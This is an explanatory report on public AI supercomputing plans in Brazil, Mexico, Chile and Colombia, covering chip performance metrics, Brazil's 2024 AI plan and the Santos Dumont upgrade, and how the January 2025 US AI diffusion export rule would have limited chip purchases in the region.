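# Public AI computing plans in Brazil, Mexico, Chile and Colombia under US chip export rules

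## Latin America's public computers and US chip controls before 2025

Since 2024 the governments of Brazil, Mexico, Chile and Colombia have planned publicly owned or shared computers that universities, ministries and local companies could use to develop artificial intelligence (AI). US companies, above all Nvidia, design nearly all the specialized AI chips these governments want for the computers. The plans therefore depend partly on US export controls, the laws that let the US government require its approval before certain goods go to a foreign buyer. In 2023 and 2024 an ordinary buyer in any of the four countries did not need this approval for AI chips. The US government changed that in January 2025 and has revised its policy several times since.

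### AI chips and how to count them

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or a GPU (graphics processing unit, after its original use), is a processor that does many small calculations at once. The most important of these is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. A neural network consists largely of multiplications between big tables of numbers, which break down into multiply-accumulates, most of which can run at the same time. A conventional processor divides them among a few dozen cores. The H100, the Nvidia chip that became the industry's standard of comparison in 2023 and 2024, has 16,896 cores for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 528 "tensor cores" that multiply whole blocks of numbers together, according to Nvidia (2022).

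One such chip is far too little to train a large language model. Its memory holds 80 gigabytes, while a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) fills 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and training adds working data on top of that. Time is the bigger obstacle. A training run of 10²⁴ operations, modest for a commercial model by 2024, would occupy a single H100 for about 32 years at its theoretical 16-bit speed. A thousand chips would need 12 days, and somewhat longer in practice, since no chip sustains its peak. Leading developers' runs were ten or more times larger, which is why they needed thousands of chips. The chips also have to exchange partial results continually, so the links between them matter nearly as much as the chips, and a hundred chips scattered over ten campuses cannot do the work of a hundred in one room. An H100 passes data to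 its neighbors in the same server at up to 900 gigabytes per second, and a dedicated network joins the servers.

Governments and suppliers usually give a machine's speed in petaflops, each a thousand trillion calculations per second. The figure means little until one knows how long the numbers are. Weather models and physics simulations generally use 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate much coarser numbers of 16 or even 8 bits, and the shorter the number, the more of them a chip can handle in a second. For the H100 the range is wide:

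| Number format | H100 speed on tensor cores (trillion operations per second) | Speed × bit length |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | about 4,300 |
| 16-bit | 989 | about 15,800 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | about 15,800 |

Nvidia's specification sheet lists higher speeds than the table, 1,979 for 16 bits and 3,958 for 8, because it assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page notes that the speeds halve without it. The table uses the speeds without sparsity, as listed by the supercomputing specialist Lockwood.

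The number of chips needed to reach a given petaflop figure depends heavily on the number format. When the National Autonomous University of Mexico announced a purchase, it specified at least 3 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic (UNAM, 2026). That is the theoretical output of about 45 H100s, but two would be enough to reach the same figure in 8-bit arithmetic.

US regulators get round the problem by multiplying speed by bit length. The result is total processing performance, or TPP, which Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

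TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates a chip can do per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Counted this way, an H100 working in 8-bit numbers does about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiplying by the 8 bits gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The 16-bit calculation gives the same result and the 64-bit calculation gives a much lower one, but the rule uses the highest value, calculated without sparsity.

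Dividing a machine's total TPP by 15,800 gives its size in H100-equivalents, the unit used in later debates about national limits. The H100's predecessor, the A100, has a TPP of 4,992, so it counts as a little under a third of an H100. The unit is convenient but crude, because TPP leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips.

### How US law applies to a sale abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, keeps a list of controlled products. Each product has a classification number, such as 3A090 for advanced chips or 4A090 for computers that contain them, and its entry gives the destinations that require a license. If the buyer's country is one of them, the seller must apply to BIS before shipping unless the rules provide an exception.

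The controls can apply even if the seller is not American and is not shipping from the United States. Sending a controlled server from Texas to São Paulo is an export. Sending the same server from a warehouse in Mexico to Brazil is a re-export, and selling it to another company inside Brazil is an in-country transfer. All three can require a license, which is why the entries cover shipments "to or within" a destination. Chips often never enter the United States, since the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the H100. To control these chips, BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with US technology or software.

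The Brazilian oil company Petrobras switched on a supercomputer called Pégaso in 2022. According to BNamericas' *Spotlight*, the French group Atos developed it, the Brazilian company Positivo assembled the servers in Brazil, and its AI chips are Nvidia A100s. If US law had then required a license for Brazil, buying from a French supplier and assembling the servers in Brazil would not by themselves have exempted Petrobras from that requirement.

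The first US controls on AI chips did not cover Latin America. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced them in October 2022 to slow China's military modernization, and they applied only to China until BIS extended them to Macau in January 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security 2023). They covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. In October 2023, BIS replaced the data-exchange test with one for performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area in square millimeters (National Law Review). The new rule required a license for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and for less powerful data center chips with a high enough performance density. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, and the A100's is 192 points above it.

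The October 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to more countries. It covered shipments to or within countries on three BIS lists of countries of concern: D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (US arms embargoes), excluding some close partners. Venezuela is on those lists, but Brazil, Mexico, Chile and Colombia are not. An older control on very fast complete computers stayed in force, with a standing exception for most countries. A Brazilian ministry or a Mexican university could therefore order H100s in 2024 without applying for a US license. The local subsidiary of a Chinese company did need a license, because BIS also considered where a buyer's parent company had its headquarters.

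In *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, Fang-Wei Lin and Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also describe non-Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips before 2025 as nearly unrestricted.

Buyers did run into shortages. The University of Sonora, in northwestern Mexico, chose processors from the US company AMD for a cluster it began planning in 2023. In an AMD case study, the head of the university's computing center cites lower prices and faster delivery, and the company adds that an existing GPU supplier could not meet demand. The case study is marketing, so it is weak evidence of the processors' merits, but its account of the shortage is plausible, and nothing in it concerns export licenses.

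### The region's machines in 2023 and 2024

Brazil was well ahead of its neighbors, mostly because of oil. Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, uses supercomputers to turn sound-wave echoes from under the seabed into images of possible oil fields. According to HPCwire's *Inside Petrobras' Resurgent Investment in HPC* (2023), the company had about three petaflops in 2018 and then installed a larger flagship every year for four years, ending with Pégaso. It also bought a supercomputer specifically for AI, called Tatu, which has 224 A100s and went live in March 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Petrobras deploys first AI supercomputer*. These computers serve the company's own exploration and research, and are public only in the sense that the state controls Petrobras.

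Published figures for Pégaso's speed include 19, 21 and 42 petaflops, and all three are defensible. A copy of the November 2023 Top500 ranking in *Brazil supercomputers top500 nov2023* (efurlanm, 2024) gives a measured speed of 19.07 petaflops on the standard test and a theoretical peak of 42. Before the machine was running, The Next Platform reported a peak of almost 21 petaflops from 2,016 GPUs. The two peaks most likely differ because an A100 does 9.7 trillion 64-bit operations per second on its ordinary cores and 19.5 trillion on its tensor cores. Multiplied by 2,016, these come to 19.6 and 39.3 petaflops, and the machine's conventional processors would supply most of the rest. For AI work, Pégaso, the largest computer in Latin America, was equivalent to about 640 H100s.

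Researchers outside Petrobras had much less computing power. Brazil's main academic machine was Santos Dumont, at the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC) in Petrópolis, near Rio de Janeiro. Early in 2024, shortly before an upgrade, it had a capacity of 5.1 petaflops and more than 2,000 active users, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Brazil improves its supercomputer infrastructure*. That capacity was spread across four kinds of hardware. The main 2019 section had a peak of 2.73 petaflops and a measured performance of 1.85, according to TOP500. The smaller university centers were full. The head of one in Campinas told Pesquisa FAPESP that his machines were "100% occupied" and had a long waiting list.

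The usual figure for Mexico's fastest computer is 2.3 petaflops. IntelliNews' *Mexico to build $327mn supercomputer as it races to close AI gap* (2025) reported that officials gave this figure in November 2025, comparing it with 42 petaflops for Pégaso. It matches Yuca, the University of Sonora's AMD cluster, which has 12 GPUs. Heras Sánchez's presentation *Supercómputo e IA* (2025) lists Yuca's performance as 2.3 petaflops in theory and 1.5 in 64-bit tests.

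Yuca, however, is too recent to serve as Mexico's pre-2025 baseline. *Evolución del Supercómputo en la Universidad de Sonora* (Heras Sanchez, Vidal Quintanar and colleagues, 2025) still described it in the future tense in February 2025, and the university's usage records begin that April. The National Autonomous University's supercomputers are a better guide to Mexico's earlier capacity. They had a combined theoretical speed of about 0.3 petaflops in 2020 (UNAM, 2020).

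| System | Owner | Measured speed (petaflops, 64-bit) | Theoretical peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pégaso (2022) | Petrobras | 19.07 | 42.00 |
| Dragão (2021) | Petrobras | 8.98 | 14.01 |
| Santos Dumont, 2019 section | LNCC | 1.85 | 2.73 |
| Yuca (2025) | University of Sonora | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Chile and Colombia relied on academic centers, including the National Laboratory for High Performance Computing at the University of Chile and the supercomputing center of the Industrial University of Santander in Colombia. Chile, Colombia and Mexico had no machines in the November 2024 edition of the Top500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest known supercomputers. BNamericas counted ten Latin American systems on that list, nine in Brazil and one in Argentina. Their combined measured speed was about 73 petaflops, roughly 4 percent of that of El Capitan, the US government machine in first place.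 Petrobras owned six of the ten systems, which accounted for more than 60 percent of the combined speed.

The ranking measures AI capacity imperfectly. It scores computers on 64-bit arithmetic and lists only those their owners choose to submit, so it can miss commercial data centers entirely. It probably still gives a fair picture of what the region's public researchers could use.

### Why own a machine

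Many governments rent computing power by the hour from cloud companies. One reason to own it instead is access. William Wolf, an engineer at the University of Campinas, told Pesquisa FAPESP that his colleagues' aerospace work on supercomputers in the United States and France took six months on average, because of queues and proposal reviews, and that they often had to share results with foreign groups before processing them. Some of the data were commercially sensitive. The University of Sonora listed data protection and "digital sovereignty" among the aims of Yuca. Mexico's science ministry, Secihti, linked public supercomputing to national sovereignty and to better services in health, education and energy in *Supercomputadoras* (2025). President Claudia Sheinbaum argued that Mexico lacked the capacity to do the data processing that AI requires, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2025).

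Ownership has drawbacks that these statements don't mention. Hardware ages fast. Pégaso entered the TOP500 in 33rd place in 2022 and stood 70th two years later, and the list now includes a newer Petrobras machine with H100s at almost four times Pégaso's measured speed. An owner also pays for idle hours, whereas a cloud customer would rent fewer hours. Between April and August 2025, Yuca's users logged about 23,400 hours of GPU time, roughly half of what 12 cards could have supplied if the university counts hours per card. Almost half of the logged time went on the center's own speed tests. A new machine takes time to attract users, and the full queues in Campinas suggest that demand exists.

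"Sovereignty" in these plans mostly means control of the site, the data and the job queue, but not of the chip supply. Santos Dumont's main 2019 section uses Intel and Nvidia processors, Pégaso uses AMD and Nvidia processors, and Yuca uses only AMD processors, so all three depend on American designs.

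## Brazil's 2024 AI plan and the supercomputer it promised

Brazil's science ministry published a national AI strategy in 2021, but critics complained that it lacked deadlines, targets and measures of progress, according to Johansson Neto, Farias da Costa and Gaspar's *Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) of 2024* (2024). In March 2024 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked for a new plan. He wanted one the government could carry out and show to the world, and he called for a "genuinely Guarani" policy, a reference to one of the country's Indigenous peoples, according to Jornal da Chapada's *Lula lança Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (2024). The resulting Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan, or PBIA, had a budget of R$23 billion (about $4 billion) and promised one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers.

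### How the government wrote the plan

Lula asked the National Council for Science and Technology, an advisory body of ministers, researchers and business representatives, to draft the plan. A working group under the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) had about four months to write it. The group received more than 300 proposals from council members and held six workshops and over 30 meetings with individual institutions, according to the slides in the council's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024). The council approved the text on July 29, according to the state technology company Serpro, and Lula received it the next day at the opening of a national science conference.

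The final version came out almost a year later, in June 2025, according to LNCC Artificial Intelligence Institute's *Final Version* (2025). The total budget and the amount for each part of the plan had not changed, but the list of 54 long-term actions had. In July 2024, nearly every action had a cost, a funding source and a goal, usually with a deadline. MCTI's *AI for the Good of All* (2025) leaves out all of these. According to one chapter, each action still has a goal with "defined deadlines", but the annex gives only the problem and the expected benefits.

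The ministry intends to update the annex regularly. A working group of ministries and funding agencies must report on progress every year, according to MCTI's *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos*, an August 2025 presentation. The July 2024 slides are the better source for the cost and timing of individual actions.

### Where the money comes from and where it goes

The plan has a set of short-term projects and five "axes", or areas of long-term work:

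| Part of the plan | Main contents | Budget, 2024–2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term projects | Hospital diagnosis, advice for farmers, school attendance | R$435 million |
| 1. Infrastructure and AI development | Supercomputers, chip development, Portuguese language models | R$5.79 billion |
| 2. Education and training | Courses, scholarships, public information | R$1.15 billion |
| 3. Public services | Government cloud, data sharing, AI tools for ministries | R$1.76 billion |
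| 4. Business innovation | Finance for industry, data centers, startups | R$13.79 billion |
| 5. Regulation and governance | Guides, research on AI risks | R$103 million |
| Total | | R$23.03 billion |

The plan is only partly government-funded, although Data Center Dynamics' *Brazil's National Scientific Computing lab begins upgrade of Santos Dumont supercomputer* calls it a "government-funded plan". More than half of the money, R$12.72 billion, is credit that borrowers have to repay. Most of this credit comes from the national development bank, BNDES, and the federal innovation agency, Finep. Another R$5.57 billion is grants from the national science fund, FNDCT. The ordinary federal budget supplies R$2.90 billion, an amount the council marked as subject to confirmation every year. Private companies contribute R$1.06 billion, state companies R$0.43 billion and other sources R$0.36 billion.

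The headline figure is therefore a poor guide to how much the government would spend on computers. One action, lending for AI projects in industry, accounts for R$9.1 billion. A Brazilian government table from April 2025 shows that this action receives no grants from the science fund.

The infrastructure axis depends much more on grants. Of its R$5.79 billion, about R$3.0 billion is for computing hardware and networks, R$1.4 billion for data and software, R$873 million for research and R$500 million for clean energy and efficient cooling. The hardware program breaks down as follows:

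| Action | Budget | Goal in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer | R$1.8 billion | A top-five machine within five years |
| Development of AI chips and servers | R$765 million | Chips in 24 months, two full racks of servers in 36 |
| Equipment for research institutions | R$250 million | 25 projects in five years |
| Regional supercomputing centers | R$125 million | Expansion of five centers in two years |
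| Fast network links | R$52 million | All centers connected by 2028 |
| Sharing with other developing countries | R$50 million | 30 joint projects by 2028 |

The supercomputer accounts for about 60 percent of the hardware program's budget but only 8 percent of the whole plan's. The R$1.8 billion for it was to come from science fund grants, Petrobras and FAPESP, the research foundation of the state of São Paulo. The slides do not show how much each would contribute.

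Johansson Neto and colleagues arrive at a different figure for computing, R$4.8 billion, because they sorted the actions by purpose rather than by axis. Their figure is best treated as approximate, because the amounts in their categories add up to about R$24.4 billion, while they put the total for the same actions at R$22.5 billion.

### What the plan means by sovereignty

In the final version, MCTI defines sovereignty in AI as having Brazilian capabilities along the whole production chain, from research to uses in health and security. It says the country should control its data and critical technologies, rely less on foreign products and take "precautions against potential technological curtailment measures". The ministry does not name any government that might impose such measures. American controls are an obvious possibility, since by June 2025 the United States had introduced its January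 2025 export rule and stopped enforcing it. The council's July 2024 slides have no comparable phrase, but they are far shorter than the final text, so its absence there does not show that the US rule prompted the wording.

The plan would pay R$1.1 billion for Brazilian datasets and language models in Portuguese, and R$292.5 million for a national "software stack", the layers of programs that run AI applications on the hardware.

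Hardware is the weak point, and the ministry acknowledges that Brazil depends on foreign suppliers for specialized AI equipment. It plans to develop chips and servers with international partners. The original schedule allowed 12 months to find at least two partners and 24 months to develop the chips. This was very fast for a country without a factory able to make advanced processors, and even a successful Brazilian design would probably have gone to a foreign manufacturer. The plan also sets aside more than twice as much for buying the supercomputer as for developing domestic hardware. The supercomputer is the largest item in a program for technological independence, but at least until Brazil had its own chips, buying it would add to the country's purchases from foreign chip designers.

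Outside observers are skeptical too. The Next Platform's *Brazil Lays The Hardware Foundation For Its AI Ambitions* concludes that Brazil must use foreign hardware. In *Soberana AI* (2025), Lambauer, of the law firm KLA Advogados, says relative autonomy is the realistic aim because the processors in Brazil's supercomputers and data centers are all imported. Johansson Neto and colleagues add that the large sums for industrial AI will mostly go to established companies and cannot do much on their own to reduce the country's digital dependence.

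### The sovereign cloud

The plan uses the word "sovereign" most literally for a government cloud, a set of data centers where ministries would keep confidential files. Only public bodies or state companies would manage it. Serpro, which processes data for the federal government, and Dataprev, which does the same for social security, are responsible for the work. The goal in July 2024 was to move all officially classified data there by 2027, at a cost of R$1 billion.

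Sovereignty here means control over where the data are stored, who runs the site and who can read the files. Lambauer notes that the state would hold the encryption keys, so an outside supplier could not read the files without the state's cooperation. The system would still need imported processors, but storing confidential records takes far fewer AI chips than training language models, so US chip controls would probably affect this system less than the supercomputer.

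The slides list two state companies, Serpro and Dataprev, as the source of the full R$1 billion for the cloud, yet they put the contribution of all state companies to the whole plan at R$0.43 billion. The council may have counted part of the cloud under the federal budget, since ministries pay the two firms for their services, but it doesn't explain the difference. The ministry was still showing the R$0.43 billion figure in August 2025.

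### The Santos Dumont upgrade

LNCC, the laboratory in Petrópolis, had arranged the first machine delivered under the plan's name before the plan existed. On March 27, 2024, at a Brazil-France economic forum, it signed an agreement with Eviden, the supercomputing brand of the French group Atos, to expand the Santos Dumont supercomputer. Lula had asked for an AI plan just under three weeks earlier. Petrobras paid for the $19.4 million contract, according to LNCC's *Expansão do Supercomputador Santos Dumont*. Eviden later described the upgrade as the first step in the PBIA, but the government adopted it into the plan only after the agreement was signed.

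Oil money had also paid for the previous expansion. TB Petroleum's *Libra Consortium invested R$ 63 million to expand Santos Dumont's processing capacity* lists Petrobras, the oil consortium's technology partners and Brazilian scientists among the users of the expanded machine. The Next Platform notes that it is unclear how much of the newer hardware Petrobras may use.

Eviden's *Santos Dumont, LNCC supercomputer, receives fourfold upgrade* describes five groups of equipment, most of it on "blades", thin units that slide into a shared rack. Multiplying the blades or nodes (individual computers) by the chips in each gives these totals:

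| Equipment | Chips | Designer |
|---|---|---|
| 62 blades | 248 H100 AI chips, with 124 Xeon conventional processors | Nvidia, Intel |
| 36 blades | 144 Grace Hopper superchips | Nvidia |
| 18 nodes on 6 blades | 36 MI300A chips | AMD |
| 60 nodes on 20 blades | 120 EPYC conventional processors | AMD |
| 4 nodes | Grace conventional processors | Nvidia |

A Grace Hopper superchip joins a conventional processor to an H100-generation GPU. AMD's MI300A, which is also used in El Capitan, combines both functions in a single package. An early Data Center Dynamics report, *Eviden to provide upgrade to LNCC's supercomputer in Brazil*, counted 62 GPUs, apparently by treating each four-GPU blade as a single GPU.

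The upgrade brought 392 Nvidia GPUs to Petrópolis. Including the AMD chips, which have a similar 8-bit speed, the upgrade comes to roughly 430 H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of Pégaso's total. That is a large gain for Brazilian academics, though modest by international standards. France's public research supercomputer Jean Zay, which Eviden also expanded, has 1,456 H100s, according to CNRS, the French national research center.

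Eviden gives the new speed as 18.85 petaflops, while LNCC expected the upgrade to add 17. Eviden most likely added the 1.85 petaflops of the 2019 section to the 17 new ones. The "fourfold" increase in its headline is consistent with a comparison to the 5.1 petaflops available early in 2024. Eviden also claims an increase of 575 percent over the original 2015 machine, but this cannot be right, because that machine had 1.1 petaflops and 18.85 is about 17 times that.

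TOP500's *Santos Dumont* gives the best measurement, 14.29 petaflops on the standard 64-bit test, and a theoretical peak of 20.26. The entry seems to leave out the AMD equipment, because the two main Nvidia groups account for all 68,064 of the listed cores if each GPU counts as 132 cores, one for each of its processing blocks. The older machine had been missing from the ranking because of its mix of hardware, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. Testing only the Nvidia groups would have made it easier for the machine to return to the list.

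Installation began around December 2024, and Atos' *Santos Dumont, LNCC supercomputer, receives fourfold upgrade* (2025) announced the finished upgrade on July 9, 2025. The machine had already entered the TOP500 in November 2024, so Eviden probably ran the test before LNCC had finished installing it. Researchers have since used the upgraded machine for language models. *Efficient Deployment of a 685B-Parameter Open-Source LLM* describes a chatbot service for LNCC's academic users that runs on a single node with four H100s. Those chips have 320 gigabytes of memory in total, so a model with 685 billion parameters fits entirely in that memory only if it is compressed to less than four bits per parameter. The service is useful, but running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one.

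The purchase also shows how American technology reaches a Brazilian laboratory that has signed no contract with an American chip company. Eviden buys the Nvidia chips, builds them into servers at its factory in France and ships the servers to Petrópolis. Nvidia also supplied the network that connects the nodes and the mathematical software for the TOP500 test.

As with Pégaso, the chips remained under US jurisdiction even though the supplier was French. Brazil faced no license requirement in 2024, however, and the equipment arrived shortly before the US government announced its January 2025 rule. Europe also depends on US chips. The buyers of Alice Recoque, a far larger European supercomputer, selected Eviden together with AMD, according to CEA's *EuroHPC JU and the Jules Verne consortium selected Eviden*, although a European company is designing the conventional processors.

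### Could Brazil afford a top-five machine?

In July 2024 the council set a goal of placing Santos Dumont among the five fastest computers on the TOP500 list within five years. The final plan promises a specialized AI supercomputer that is "Top 5 Worldwide", but gives no date and names no ranking. The International Trade Administration's *Brazil Advanced Science, AI, Infrastructure projects* gives 2027 as the completion date and presents the project as an opportunity for American companies. That agency is part of the US Commerce Department, as is BIS.

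It matters that the plan does not name the ranking behind its top-five goal. The TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on 64-bit calculations, so a computer built only for AI could be among the world's most useful for training models and still rank poorly. Even a top-five place would not put Brazil level with the leading AI companies, because many of their clusters are not on the list.

In November 2024, the fifth-fastest computer on the TOP500 list was HPC6, owned by the Italian oil company Eni, with a measured speed of 478 petaflops. In June 2025, Microsoft's Eagle ranked fifth at 561 petaflops. To reach fifth place, Brazil would have needed a machine about 33 times as fast as the upgraded Santos Dumont in November 2024, and about 39 times as fast in June 2025.

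R$1.8 billion was worth about $330 million at mid-2025 exchange rates, but how much computing it could buy depends heavily on the terms of the purchase. The Next Platform estimates that a machine of about 400 petaflops might cost $408 million. That closely matches the price of the Santos Dumont upgrade scaled up to the larger size, so the estimate is probably not independent evidence. The comparison is also generous because it uses Eviden's figure of 18.85 petaflops for Santos Dumont. If the price per petaflop is based on the 14.29 petaflops the machine achieved in the test, Brazil's money would buy about 240 petaflops, roughly half of what fifth place required in November 2024.

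Very large buyers pay less per petaflop. The US government agreed in 2019 to pay about $600 million for El Capitan, which later measured 1,742 petaflops. At that rate, Brazil's budget would buy more than 900 petaflops, enough for fourth place in either list. But the American laboratory had years of experience with such systems, and the size of its purchases gave it unusual bargaining power. Brazil's budget was therefore not absurd, but the country would have needed a much better deal than LNCC got in 2024.

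Delay makes the goal harder to reach because faster machines keep entering the TOP500 list. Santos Dumont fell from 89th place in November 2024 to 141st by June 2026, according to TOP500's *Laboratório Nacional de Computação Científica*. Brazil had not bought the promised machine when LNCC (2026) drew up terms for a new AI supercomputer. In August 2026, the government changed the plan to two machines, with both American and Chinese suppliers.

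To keep the promise, Brazil would also have needed a very large number of export-controlled chips. If each GPU performed as well as those in Santos Dumont, reaching fifth place would have taken about 13,000 H100s in late 2024 and 15,000 by mid-2025. Newer chips could have reduced the number, but Brazil would still have needed many times the 392 Nvidia GPUs it had received through France.

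## What the January 2025 US rule allowed a Latin American buyer

On January 13, 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its license requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, set out exceptions that depended on the country, the buyer and the quantity. Buyers in Brazil, Mexico, Chile and Colombia had needed no license in 2024, but could now get chips only within limits.

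Sellers had until May 15 to comply. On May 13, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, so no Latin American government ever had to buy chips under it. The limits are still worth examining because they were the only US chip quotas ever set for all four countries, and one can calculate which public machines would have fit within them.

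### What BIS wanted

BIS argued that advanced AI models could help people build chemical or biological weapons, mount cyberattacks or run mass surveillance. Training such models takes thousands of chips in one place, so BIS tried to control the models by controlling where large clusters of chips could go. According to BIS, Chinese companies had gotten around earlier US controls by buying chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover. Winter-Levy (2025) writes in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* that US officials also worried about Chinese institutions renting chips remotely from foreign data centers.

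BIS wanted some exports to continue because it thought US companies would need large clusters abroad to keep their lead, and that foreign users would find applications Americans had missed. Officials also hoped that quotas and standard approvals would replace long negotiations over licenses. The United Arab Emirates had needed licenses for AI chips since 2023, and the Emirati company G42 got its Nvidia chips only after months of negotiation, in which it gave up its Chinese investments and removed its Huawei equipment. The new rule therefore relaxed some controls on the Gulf states, but only added restrictions for Latin America.

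The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the trained numbers inside an AI model, but only for closed models more powerful than any that existed at the time. It did not restrict models whose weights are public, or the use of any model over the internet. Only the limit on chips mattered for a ministry or university in Latin America.

### Why Mexico was not in the first group

The rule divided the world into three groups, soon known as tiers. Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Canada, Japan, Spain and the United Kingdom, whose companies could keep buying chips almost freely. It included no Latin American country. Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Cuba and Venezuela, and remained almost completely shut out. Tier 2 contained all other countries, about 150 according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export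 control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025). Brazil, Mexico, Chile and Colombia were in this tier, along with India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen.

BIS gave two criteria for placing a country in Tier 1. The country's government had to have measures in place to stop advanced technology from being diverted to buyers who could not lawfully have bought it. The country also needed an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to advance security and foreign policy interests shared with the United States. BIS listed the Tier 1 countries but did not explain why it chose each one.

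Mexico was not in Tier 1, even though Canada was and both countries have had a free trade agreement with the United States, the USMCA, since 2020. GZERO Media (2025) listed Mexico among the "strategic partners" that faced a cap, and *Biden's administration proposes new rules on exporting AI chips* (Boak and O'Brien, 2025) named it along with Portugal, Israel and Switzerland.

The trade agreement, however, sets the conditions for goods to cross the three countries' borders without tariffs, and those conditions are loose for computers. A typical AI server assembled in Mexico qualifies even if every component comes from China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Mexico can turn USMCA pressure into an industrial opportunity*. Qualifying does not show that Mexican authorities could stop someone from reselling the server to a Chinese buyer, which was the concern behind BIS's first criterion. Canada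 had other credentials, including membership of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

Outside analysts have tried to work out how BIS applied its criteria. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the 18 allies as countries that had explicitly sided with Washington on China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *The AI Diffusion Framework* suggests that BIS also unofficially considered how closely a country's export controls and enforcement matched the American model. This fits the list better, since Poland and the Baltic states strongly support US security policy and were still left out. It could plausibly explain Mexico's exclusion too, but neither analysis cites any US document about Mexico, so the reason remains unknown.

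### Four routes to a chip

A government or university in Tier 2 could get access to advanced chips in four ways. Three allowed it to own the chips, and the fourth was to rent time on someone else's.

| Route | Quantity limit | Counted against the national limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year (about 1,700 H100s) | No |
| Ordinary license | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 (about 49,900 H100s) | Yes |
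| Approved local company ("national validated end user") | 633 million TPP per company at first, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | No |
| Data center of an approved US or allied company ("universal validated end user") | 7 percent of that company's own AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country | No |

The small-order exception was the easiest to use. Any buyer without a parent company in a Tier 3 country could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year, counted across all its suppliers, without a license. This was a lot by the region's standards. Pégaso, Petrobras's largest machine in 2024, comes to about 10 million TPP, so the company could have bought more than two such machines a year. The limit equals about 1,700 H100s. Even at their theoretical 16-bit speed, these would need nearly two years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold BIS set for the most advanced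 models, which explains why BIS was relaxed about orders of this size.

The exception required little paperwork. The buyer certified that it had not used up its allowance, and the seller sent BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. For a shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, the seller also had to notify BIS in advance. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the exception as a way to streamline purchases. TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs* reported that most universities and research institutions could order without obstacles.

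The allowance might have been more complicated for public buyers. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), gives it to the "ultimate parent entity" that owns the chips. That term is easy to apply to a company and its subsidiaries but much harder to apply to a state. If BIS had treated the Brazilian government as the parent of LNCC, the federal universities and Petrobras, all of them would have had to share one allowance.

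The exception also covered only chips that a seller sent directly to the buyer from abroad. Sales through distributors and transfers inside the country did not qualify. Eviden could probably still have shipped servers from France to Petrópolis. But if a Brazilian assembler had imported the chips, built the servers and sold them to a Brazilian laboratory, that sale would have needed a license. A separate exception let private manufacturers import chips for production without affecting the national limit, but it did not cover their customers' use of the finished machines.

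For anything larger, the seller had to apply for a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally approve applications until the licensed chips in a country reached 790 million TPP, and then refuse them. This total covered three years, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until at least 2028. BIS did not count chips delivered before 2025, and it stopped counting chips that failed or left the country. It planned to publish each country's running total, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The limit reserved no share for governments, so a ministry and a private data center drew on the same total, and whichever obtained its license first got the chips.

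The cap was fixed in TPP, so the number of chips it allowed depended on the model. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or about 13,200 of the still newer GB300s. The total computing power allowed would have stayed the same, so CSIS's conclusion that the cap would shrink over time is slightly misleading. But each country would have fallen further behind the leaders. BIS set the allowances for approved local companies at about one year behind the largest training clusters, which meant 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and 320,000 in 2027. A country that put its whole national limit into one cluster would have been roughly a year behind in early 2025. By 2027, the same cluster would have been less than a sixth of the size BIS associated with being a year behind.

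Chips below the control threshold did not count toward the rule's limits. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the example of the H20, a slower Nvidia chip. A country could have imported any number of such chips to run finished models, though they would have been a poor choice for training large ones.

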